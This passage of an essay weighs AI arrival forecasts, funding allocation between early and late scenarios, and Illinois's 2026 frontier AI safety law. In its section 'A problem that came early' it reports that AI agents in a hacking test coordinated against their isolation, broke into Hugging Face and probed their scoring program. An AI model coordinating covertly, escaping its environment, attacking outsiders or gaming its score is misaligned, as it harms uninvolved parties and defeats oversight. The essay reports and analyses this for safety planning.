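Test scores may also overstate how well AI does real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared forecasts based on test scores with records of AI's performance on real work inside AI companies. After an adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, AI succeeded 80 percent of the time only on tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The estimates based on test scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

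A 33-fold gap could close quickly. If the length of task that AI can manage doubles every four months, as some recent estimates of test performance suggest, closing the gap would take about five doublings, or 20 months. But Naam finds that the length of task AI managed in practice at OpenAI grew much more slowly than that between June and October. If he is right, dates extrapolated from test results are likely to be too early.

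Recently, however, forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, AI experts had done somewhat better, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. These results are a reason to make the Forecasting Research Institute's date earlier, but they don't show by how much. A panel that underestimates progress over 18 months could still be right that AI will take decades to do the hardest parts of professional work.

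Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes a position between these. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 percent, "but not so far under 50%", and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He concludes that a plan is bad if it assumes there is more time than that, or if it fails when the crucial events come later. This is good advice whichever forecast is best, because a forecaster whose date moved two or three years in one autumn could easily have to move it again.

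### A problem that came early

Some problems that people associated with long-term AI have already appeared. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a large group of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had authorized. About 700 of them joined the attack.

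The known harm was a break-in at a real company that had nothing to do with the test. OpenAI took about a week after the attack ended to work out that its own agents were probably responsible. The incident was far less serious than the permanent loss of human control that futurists fear. The agents seem to have been mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, and METR's findings don't suggest that they wanted power. Mother Jones describes the same tendency to put a good score ahead of what the designers wanted.

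The case is therefore weak evidence for a machine takeover, but strong evidence that existing agents can coordinate, leave the environment their developers put them in, and attack outsiders in pursuit of a trivial goal. By Baum's definition, these agents are near-term AI. Work on controlling them now addresses a present danger, and researchers can test their methods against real failures. This weakens the argument from Ord's 2014 analysis that early work is likely to solve the wrong problem.

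AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) records that in October OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models on the live internet, citing "significant risks". That removes one way for an agent in training to reach outsiders, but agents still need internet access for much of the work customers pay for.

### Planning with a broad timeline

Ord argues that nobody should be confident in a narrow range of dates, whether near or distant, because well-informed people disagree too much and many of them are very unsure themselves. He gives a 10 percent chance that what he calls transformative AI, the kind described in the table, will arrive in less than 3 years and a 10 percent chance that it will take more than 100.

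A single date leaves out most of the uncertainty in a forecast. When *Broad Timelines* appeared, Kokotajlo's median date for AI as good as top experts at almost everything was 2030. But his forecast also implied a 28 percent chance that it would come during the American presidential term then in progress, 35 percent for the next term, 13 percent for the one after that, and 24 percent for later. By that forecast, a government that planned only for the most likely term would have had a 65 percent chance of being unprepared.

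Officials who hear that experts are this uncertain can make two mistakes. One is to pick whichever plausible date suits them. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as normal because it might not erupt. The other mistake is to wait until the uncertainty goes away. Waiting can make sense when people will learn something in time to use it, but Ord thinks the date of transformative AI will probably stay uncertain until the AI is almost here, when only crude emergency measures would be possible.

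He recommends hedging, which means giving early dates somewhat more attention than their probability alone would justify, because people would be least prepared for an early arrival. He thinks governments, academics and civil society hedge too little. Professionals who already work on AI risk may hedge too much, and he worries that some have gone beyond hedging and are betting that AI will come soon.

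The bet does harm if it leads people to abandon slow projects. Ord expects a book to take about five years to have a real effect, counting the time to plan it, write it and find readers. He puts the chance that transformative AI arrives within five years at one in five, so a book keeps about 80 percent of the value it would have without a deadline. He once doubted whether there was time to write *The Precipice*, and people now tell him that reading it led them to work on major risks. More than 10,000 people have joined Giving What We Can, another of his examples, which he and MacAskill started in 2009 to encourage donations to effective charities.

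Suppose a slow project would do three times as much good as quick work requiring the same effort, if it finishes before advanced AI arrives. The slow project is better as long as the chance of its being too late is below two-thirds. If that chance is one in five, Ord's figure, the slow project is worth 2.4 times as much as the quick work. According to Wiblin, Ord conceded in the July interview that a five-year project might lose as much as half its value, but said this hardly matters if it would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact. Few projects are that good. In the essay, Ord guesses more cautiously that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time once they allow for the date of AI.

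Both the essay and the interview came before METR's November report. Anyone who found that report convincing should use a higher chance than one in five, but the calculation is the same. The slow project in the example is still slightly better at 60 percent but slightly worse at 70 percent.

If advanced AI arrives late, it will also arrive in a less familiar world. Ord suggests that by 2035 different companies could be leading the field, China might have overtaken the United States in making chips, and high unemployment could have made strict regulation popular. People planning for that world should put less effort into winning over the people who run today's companies and governments. They should also avoid saying things that will discredit them if nothing dramatic has happened by then. A researcher who tells a legislator that AI will take over in 2027 may struggle to be heard again in 2029.

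### The case for concentrating on early dates

Some researchers think most people in the field should go further than Ord and prepare mainly for advanced AI arriving within about five years. They argue that a year of work does much more good if AI comes early, so this focus can make sense even if early arrival isn't more likely than not.

One reason to focus on scenarios where advanced AI arrives early, which a reader of Ord's 2014 essay also gave, is that few other people will have contributed by then. Owen Cotton-Barratt argued in *Allocating Risk Mitigation Across Time* (2015) that because extra work on a risk achieves less as more people join in, the field as a whole could be underinvesting in early scenarios even if they are unlikely.

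The near future is also easier to plan for. A researcher preparing for advanced AI in 2028 knows roughly which companies will build the systems, how those systems will work and which officials will regulate them. Advanced AI would probably also be more dangerous if it arrived early, since society would have had less time to prepare. Ord accepts much of this, and agreed in the interview that work on short timelines is more concrete and more neglected.

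The remaining argument is that preparing for an early arrival also helps if AI comes late, while preparing for a late arrival less often helps if AI comes early. A method for detecting deception in today's agents might still work, with some changes, on agents in 2035, but a training program whose first graduates finish in 2032 would not help if advanced AI arrived in 2028. How much early work carries over is one of the main points of disagreement. Ord expects the world to change so much that plans tailored to current conditions may be of little use later.

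The greatest weakness in the case for early dates is that more danger doesn't always mean more chance to help. Mowshowitz writes that he has not seen a plan that could make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody builds it in 2027. If an early arrival would be a disaster whatever the team of five did this year, their research would achieve nothing in that case, however neglected it was. Delaying AI would then be more useful than rushing the research. Lifland and colleagues reach this conclusion themselves and call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A successful pause would postpone an early arrival and make slow projects more valuable.

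People may also give too much weight to early dates because they fear looking foolish. They would regret spending four years on a project that AI then made irrelevant, but they may never notice what was lost when they passed up a valuable slow project. Ord warns against choosing the plan that minimizes this regret over the one expected to do the most good.

### An allocation with numbers

Suppose a foundation has $9 million to divide between preparing for early, middle and late arrivals. It gives them chances of 20, 40 and 40 percent. Because other people will do less to prepare for an early arrival, the foundation judges that effort is worth 4 units in the early case, 1.5 in the middle case and 1 in the late case. Multiplying each chance by the value of effort gives the weights:

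- Early: 0.2 × 4 = 0.8
- Middle: 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6
- Late: 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

The early case has the largest weight even though it is half as likely as either of the others. Its share of the money should depend on how quickly returns diminish.

If returns are constant, the last million spent on a case does as much good as the first. Each million produces 0.8 units in the early case, 0.6 in the middle case and 0.4 in the late case, so the foundation should put all $9 million into the early case.

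Under logarithmic returns, each doubling of spending on a case adds the same amount of good, so going from $1 million to $2 million helps as much as going from $4 million to $8 million. With wᵢ for the weight of a case and xᵢ for the money spent on it, the foundation wants to make this total as large as possible:

w₁ ln x₁ + w₂ ln x₂ + w₃ ln x₃

An extra dollar spent on a case adds wᵢ/xᵢ to the total. The total is largest when this amount is the same for every case, because otherwise the foundation could gain by moving a dollar from one case to another. Spending should therefore be proportional to the weights, which means $4 million for the early case, $3 million for the middle and $2 million for the late, or about 44, 33 and 22 percent of the budget.

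The next table shows how the shares change with the assumptions. Returns are logarithmic except in the row for square-root returns, where spending has to quadruple to do twice as much good.

| Assumption | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 44% | 33% | 22% |
| Chances of 50, 30 and 20 percent | 75% | 17% | 8% |
| Chances of 10, 40 and 50 percent | 27% | 40% | 33% |
| Early effort worth 1 instead of 4 | 17% | 50% | 33% |
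| Square-root returns | 55% | 31% | 14% |
| A quarter of early effort also helps in each later case | 89% | 11% | 0% |

Raising the chance of an early arrival from 10 to 50 percent raises the early case's share from 27 to 75 percent. But two people with the same forecast could still divide their money very differently. One who agrees with Mowshowitz that nobody has a good plan for 2027 might set the value of early effort at 1 and give the early case 17 percent. Another who thinks a quarter of early work carries over to the later cases would give it 89 percent, since money spent on the early case would then prepare for all three. The foundation may learn more by studying how well past safety research has carried over to newer systems than by commissioning another forecast.

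The shares describe how all funders' combined spending should be divided, so a small donor shouldn't simply copy them. Suppose other funders have already spent $500 million on the early case, $250 million on the middle and $150 million on the late. With the original weights, the ideal division of that $900 million would have been $400 million, $300 million and $200 million. An extra dollar now does the most good in the late case, so the foundation should spend its whole $9 million there, even though the late case has the smallest weight.

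The same reasoning applies to people. Wiblin summarizes Ord's view as being that somebody should prepare for each plausible date, but no individual has to prepare for all of them. A researcher with a good contact at an AI company might work on next year's models while a colleague spends ten years rising through a government department. The team of five is probably too small to divide among three cases, and should choose the one where it can add most to what others are doing.

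### Spending now or saving for later

A foundation can also keep some of its money and decide later. Saving lets the money grow and gives the foundation time to learn, but the money may be of little use if advanced AI arrives before anyone spends it.

MacAskill addressed part of this question in a 2020 paper, where he doubted that the present is the "hinge of history", the most influential time there will ever be. He measured a period's influence by how much good someone could do by spending a given amount of resources then instead of passing them on. If humanity lasts another 10,000 centuries and each is equally likely to be the most influential, the chance that it is this one is about one in 10,000 before looking at any evidence. Later generations will also know more, so they may make better use of the resources.

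The usual reply is that only one century will be the first in which people build machines more capable than themselves, and choices made then could limit everyone who comes later. But a donor doesn't need to settle this. Even if the present is far from the most influential time in history, it could still be a better time to spend than 2040 if opportunities get worse faster than the donor's money grows.

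The economist Philip Trammell argues for saving in his work on patient philanthropy. Most donors and governments prefer benefits sooner, so they spend quickly on the problems of their own time. A patient donor, who cares as much about people in 2126 as about people today, can leave present problems to them and invest. The investment earns interest partly because impatient people will pay to have money now. At a real return of 5 percent, $1 million becomes about $131 million in a century.

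We can use Ord's forecast to see how the arrival of AI affects this argument. Suppose that savings become useless once transformative AI arrives, and that until then a dollar does the same amount of good whenever the donor spends it.

| Years of saving | Value of $1 at 5 percent growth | Chance that AI has not arrived | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.16 | 90% | $1.04 |
| 5 | $1.28 | 80% | $1.02 |
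| 12 | $1.80 | 50% | $0.90 |
| 100 | $131.50 | 10% | $13.15 |

Saving for a few years makes almost no difference, and saving until 2038 loses a little. Saving for a century has an expected value of $13.15, but the whole gain comes from the one case in ten where AI takes more than 100 years. If there is also a 2 percent chance each year that a government seizes the money or later trustees waste it, that expected value falls to about $1.74.

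Assuming that a dollar does equal good at any time favors saving. In the allocation example, effort for an early arrival was worth four times as much as effort for a late one, partly because so few people are doing it. If a dollar spent today does even 10 percent more good than a dollar spent in five years, spending today is better. The case for spending now is much stronger for someone with shorter timelines. Anyone who puts a 50 percent chance on AI automating all white-collar work before 2028, the middle of the range from Lifland and colleagues, would expect to lose nearly half the money's value by holding it until then.

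In 2022, Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built a more detailed model of how quickly funders should spend on making AGI safe. They concluded that funders as a group should spend at least 5 percent of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35 percent, when the actual rate was at most about 3 percent. A $100 million fund that earns 5 percent a year stays roughly the same size if it spends 5 percent a year, but shrinks to about $32 million after three years if it spends 35 percent at the start of each year.

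Those results date from 2022, before ChatGPT was released and most forecasts for advanced AI moved earlier. Shorter timelines raise the best rate of spending. Incidents like the one at Hugging Face also raise it, because funders can now pay for tests on agents that already misbehave rather than guesses about hypothetical ones.

If AI can soon do a large share of safety research, a funder with cash available then could buy years of work in a few weeks, which is a reason to save some money. Mother Jones reports that many OpenAI employees use AI worth tens of thousands of dollars a day in their work. The research would still require experienced people to choose the questions and check the answers, and a funder can't hire and train them in a few weeks. It makes sense to spend on people and institutions now and keep a reserve mainly for computing power.

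## How to find work that helps in both the near and the long term

A researcher who learns to test AI systems by auditing a program that courts use can later apply the same skills to far more capable systems. Such work appeals to people who don't trust their own forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, because it keeps some of its value whether that happens soon or late.

In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, Baum gives two reasons why one action can help in both the near and the long term. It may improve how people deal with both kinds of problem today. For example, regular meetings between computer scientists and legislators can improve this year's debates about biased software and about superintelligence. Or it may have effects that last until advanced AI arrives, as a safety method or a regulator might.

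Effects that are supposed to last may not. If a new regulator has a 5 percent chance each year of losing its powers, it has a 77 percent chance of keeping them for 5 years, 54 percent for 12 years and 8 percent for 50 years. Someone who expects advanced AI in 2038 can therefore rely on today's institutions much more than someone who expects it in the 2070s.

### Norms, technical research and policy

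Baum's 2018 paper looked for work that presentists and futurists could both support. He observed that both camps include people he called societalists, who care about AI's effects on society, and intellectualists, who care mainly about the AI itself. He argued that this division matters more than the one between presentists and futurists. Societalists will disagree about which effects matter most, but they all gain if more researchers care about AI's effects on society. He suggested three kinds of work.

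One way to help in both the near and the long term is to make it normal for AI researchers to try to benefit society. Baum would start with present issues, such as discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, because researchers already accept that these are real. He expected this to help with long-term AI too. Norms can last, as those against slavery and racism have, so researchers might still follow them when building more advanced systems. Some researchers who start thinking about ethics may also come to care about future generations.

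However, people who accept a norm of benefiting society can still disagree about what it requires. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and it pursues that mission by trying to build AGI. A futurist who wants development to slow down would gain little from recruiting more people who share OpenAI's view.

Baum cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose lead author, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic, as an example of technical research that helps in both the near and the long term. The paper discusses accidents with near-term systems, but Amodei said the same problems would matter for long-term AI. One of them is reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Ten years later, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were mainly trying to understand how their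 test was scored. The problem has clearly lasted, but that doesn't show that solutions do, because a fix that worked on a simple game-playing program in 2016 may be useless for a language model that can browse the web.

The third kind of work is policy. Rules for near-term AI give officials and legal scholars a reason to learn how the technology works, and they create government jobs for people with technical backgrounds. Baum also relays a suggestion that legislators use general wording, such as a duty to choose the design that benefits society more, so that a law still applies when the technology changes. Such a law might last a century, but it would be harder to enforce than a precise rule because a judge would struggle to decide when a company had broken it.

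*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) argues that people focused on near-term problems and people focused on long-term ones can learn from each other. Those concerned about the long term should pay attention to current research, policies and collaborations, because these could significantly affect long-term outcomes. Those concerned about the present could use long-term forecasts and contingency plans. For instance, a court about to sign a ten-year contract for scoring software would want to know whether a general-purpose agent might replace that software in three years. The value of these forecasts and plans is less certain, because forecasters disagree so widely about the dates.

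### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the reasons

People can support the same law even if they learn nothing from each other. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) propose that the two camps use an incompletely theorized agreement, a legal term for accepting a decision without sharing a theory of why it is right. A well-known example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that people with violently opposed ideologies could agree on a list of rights as long as nobody asked them why.

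Suppose 30 members of a 100-seat legislature want rules against biased software and 30 others want rules against uncontrollable AI. Neither group can pass a bill alone, but if both support independent testing of AI systems, they have 60 votes, nine more than they need. Arvind Narayanan, one of the critics who in 2023 disputed that extinction was an urgent priority, has since said that he was wrong about the distraction argument. He believes that since Biden's executive order, AI safety and AI ethics advocates have often benefited from each other's efforts, though they have generally been unwilling to work together.

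Stix and Maas acknowledge that these agreements can be brittle, may serve only as a stopgap, and can produce principles too vague to guide anyone. The disagreement tends to return when somebody has to apply those principles. If an inspector has one month to test a model, half the coalition will want her to look for racial bias and the other half for deception. An agreement therefore lasts longer if it specifies who will test what, although negotiating those details may break up the coalition.

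### The medium term and the dead zone

Baum later looked for common ground in a time period rather than a policy. His medium-term AI hypothesis is that there is an intermediate period when AI and its effects on society matter to both presentists and futurists.

Autonomous weapons could concern both presentists and futurists. A presentist may object to them because they can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians. In 2020, Baum thought medium-term AI might be able to make that distinction, which would give the presentist a reason to follow its development. A futurist might follow the same weapons because they could contribute to an arms race to build long-term AI.

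The alternative is what Baum calls a dead zone. Presentists lose interest as AI gets further from what engineers can clearly build, and futurists gain interest as human-level AI gets closer. If presentists stop caring before futurists start, nobody prepares for the years in between. A dead zone is more likely if the medium term is long, because today's techniques and institutions will then probably have less influence on what follows it.

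The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* also favors work on the middle term, a "sweet spot" 5 to 15 years ahead. It cites the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on and hard to change once people can see them. Work on present harms tends to start only after a scandal, as with racial bias in parole software, while work on human-level AI can be too abstract to guide current decisions. Looking 5 to 15 years ahead might avoid both problems.

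Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, only 12 years away. On that forecast, the sweet spot could include long-term AI itself. A long dead zone now looks less likely than it did in 2020, except to people who expect human-level AI after 2050.

### Four areas, in 2020 and since

Baum tested his hypothesis on governance institutions, collective action, companies and militaries. He reasoned from each camp's values to what it should find important, without surveying either camp. Several of his examples have developed considerably since.

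Baum found the strongest support for work that helps in both the near and the long term in governance institutions, because they can last so long. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have kept their places since 1945. His main AI example was a panel proposed by Canada and France, which he compared with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It began work in June 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI, but in 2024 it merged with the OECD's work on AI. Britain's AI Safety Institute has also survived, but under a new name and without its work on bias. Baum was right that institutions often persist, but their purposes are less durable. The Security Council is also a poor guide to how long other institutions will last, because its permanent members can veto any change to their own status.

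The evidence on collective action was unclear. Collective action is difficult because each developer may gain by cutting corners on safety, even though all would be better off if none did. Baum considered three remedies: government regulation, control by the owners of a key resource such as chip factories, and voluntary cooperation. He took some encouragement from the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and campaign groups, because it had recently admitted the Chinese company Baidu. Baidu left within weeks of the paper's publication. Chips did become a means of control, but through American export restrictions that began in 2022 rather than through demands by manufacturers.

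Baum thought the key question about companies was whether research toward general AI would make money along the way. If it did, financial incentives could make the research harder to govern. Such research now clearly makes money, and Illinois's new law on advanced AI defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, far more than OpenAI made in 2020. This supports his hypothesis, because people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction now have the same companies and products in mind. Baum also feared that companies would fund skepticism about AI's dangers to avoid regulation, whereas Calo accuses them of playing up the danger of extinction.

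Baum thought militaries might favor caution with AI because they don't want weapons that behave unpredictably, but he thought this depended on peace. An official at the US Office of Naval Research pointed out that the United States had opposed unrestricted submarine warfare until the attack on Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941. Asked whether the country would keep opposing autonomous weapons, he replied, "Is it December eighth or December sixth?" Since 2022, the war in Ukraine has pushed both sides to automate their drones, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Military AI is therefore important to both camps, as Baum expected, but there is less reason to expect militaries to be cautious with it.

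### How separate the two fields are

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They use "safety" for research on highly capable systems, deception and existential risk, and "ethics" for research on bias, accountability and other present harms.

One study started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. It kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model also judged relevant, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. About 45 percent matched only safety keywords, 46 percent only ethics keywords, and 9.5 percent both. To see who worked with whom, the study analyzed the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection.

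They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations were between authors in the same field. The separate figures for safety (73.5 percent) and ethics (68.2 percent) are lower because a collaboration across fields counts once in the overall total but is included in both fields' figures. The three percentages imply that of every 100 collaborations, about 47 were between two safety authors, 36 were between two ethics authors and 17 crossed fields. If authors had chosen partners without regard to field, about half would have crossed fields.

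The gap is real, but 83 percent probably overstates it. Fifty-one percent of authors in the network matched keywords from both lists. The three percentages are consistent only if every collaboration is within safety, within ethics or between the two, so Roytburg and Miller must have either left out these mixed authors or assigned each one to a side. But a single keyword was enough to make a paper mixed, so the 51 percent surely includes people who do little work in one of the fields. Some separation is also normal between any two specialties.

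The gap is smaller by another measure. Of the pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9 percent were connected by a chain of five or fewer collaborations, compared with 21.5 percent when the researchers shuffled the labels at random.

A few prolific authors provide most of the connections between AI safety and AI ethics. The 1 percent of authors with the most collaborators, about 46 people, were on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the fields, and the top 5 percent were on 88.1 percent. (Roytburg and Miller's abstract attributes the second figure to 5 percent of papers, but their results concern authors.) Roytburg and Miller conclude that cooperation is fragile because it depends on so few people. But with shuffled labels, the figures were almost as high, at 52.9 and 86.4 percent. Most of the concentration therefore comes from how AI researchers collaborate in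 general, so it is weak evidence of a special problem between safety and ethics.

Counting co-authored papers also misses people who read each other's work or campaign for the same law. The study is more useful for finding neglected projects. For example, Roytburg and Miller suggest that ethics researchers borrow interpretability, methods for examining what happens inside a model, to find the source of a bias. If the court program used a neural network, the team of five could try this in their audit and learn skills that would help them study more capable systems.

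### A test for measures that claim to do both

To test a claim that a policy helps with every kind of AI risk, a team can ask which present harm the policy reduces, which later risk it reduces, how it reduces each, and whether it will last until the later risk arrives.

Two parts of Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, make good test cases. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois was the third state to impose safety duties on large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require independent audits. The law, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties concern catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion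 in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

| Question | Annual audits | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| Present harm | Very large cyberattacks and help with weapons | Serious accidents and attacks, if officials can stop a repeat |
| Later risk | Loss of control over a more capable model | The same, if smaller failures come first |
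| Mechanism | An outsider checks whether the company follows its safety plan | Officials hear of a failure within 72 hours |
| Will it last? | Probably, but audits start only in 2028 | Probably, but the definitions may miss early warnings |

Neither measure would help the defendants scored by the court program. That program is almost certainly too small for the law to cover, and its harm is spread across many separate cases. The law addresses some dangers of current AI, but not the ones most presentists talk about.

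The rules for auditors are fairly strict. Auditors must be able to see unredacted documents, and they can't have a financial interest in the company or accept payment that depends on the result. They check whether the company has complied with the law and its own safety plan, but they don't certify that its models are safe. A company could follow a weak plan perfectly. Even so, the requirement gives outsiders regular access to developers, and the experience they gain would be useful when models become more dangerous.

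Incident reports could give governments the early warnings they need before they act on uncertain risks. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition of an incident is weak, because most of its categories require an injury, a death or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and began in a test of hacking ability, so a company could argue that it did not have to report a similar one. The public would also learn little, since individual reports are exempt from freedom of information requests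 and the state will publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2029.

Both measures have a reasonable chance of lasting. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the laws in California, New York and Illinois now form a national standard in practice, because developers of advanced models will operate in all three. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate these states make up roughly 40 percent of the American AI market. Under the Illinois law, companies may follow a federal law instead if it has equivalent rules on reporting and audits. Congress could still override the state laws with a weaker federal one.

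A law that lasts is useful only if companies comply with it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Timing is also a problem if Lifland and colleagues are right that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, before the first audit.

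A broader law could do better on present harms. Representative Daniel Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a bill introduced in the same legislature, would require advanced AI developers and large chatbot providers to publish a public safety and child protection plan. Companies and the public could report both kinds of incident to the attorney general. Parents worried about chatbots would have a reason to defend a reporting system that might one day also warn of a model escaping control.

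### When the two aims compete

Combining the two aims in one system doesn't provide more people to run it. Suppose a reporting office with one employee receives 1,000 complaints about chatbots, some involving children, and two reports of models deceiving their developers. At two hours each, the complaints would take her about a year. If she handles everything in the order it arrives, a warning about deception could wait for months. If she always reads those warnings first, some children will wait longer for help.

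Audits create similar competition for staff. Illinois requires auditors to have experience with people who understand the safety of advanced models, and few people have that expertise. Large developers can pay these experts far more than a public defender's office can. Until more people train for this work, a requirement to audit the biggest models could make it harder to find someone to examine the court program.

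Legislators can also trade one aim for the other. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that under SB 315, only the state may regulate AI. On that reading, Chicago could not pass its own rules on biased hiring software, even if the state never dealt with the problem. A campaigner who cares mainly about catastrophic risk might accept that limit in return for audits, but one who cares mainly about discrimination might not.

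The team of five has a similar choice. It could audit the court program, study how to control a more capable machine, or develop an auditing method that helps with both. Suppose the first two projects each score 10 for their own purpose, and the shared method scores 7 for the near term and 6 for the long term.

| Project | Near-term points | Long-term points |
|---|---|---|
| Court audit | 10 | 0 |
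| Research on control | 0 | 10 |
| Shared auditing method | 7 | 6 |

Let w be the number of near-term points that one long-term point is worth. The court audit is then worth 10, the research 10w and the shared method 7 + 6w. The shared method is the best choice only when w is between 0.5 and 1.75. If it scored 5 near-term points and 4 long-term points instead, it would never be the best choice. More generally, if a shared project achieves a fraction s of the best near-term project's benefit and a fraction l of the best long-term project's, it can be the best choice only when s + l is greater than 1.

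The court audit would prevent 60 years of imprisonment, so a w between 0.5 and 1.75 means the research on control is worth between 30 and 105 years of life. The rough estimates for that research ran from 16 years to 160,000, and most of that range is far outside these limits. Someone who accepts a high estimate should do the research, and someone who accepts the lowest should do the court audit.

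The shared method is more attractive when people with different values have to choose together. Suppose one team member sets w at 0.1 and another sets it at 10. The first values the court audit at 10, the shared method at 7.6 and the research at 1. The second values them at 10, 67 and 100. If they tossed a coin between their favorites, the first could expect 5.5 points and the second 55, so both would do better by agreeing on the shared method.
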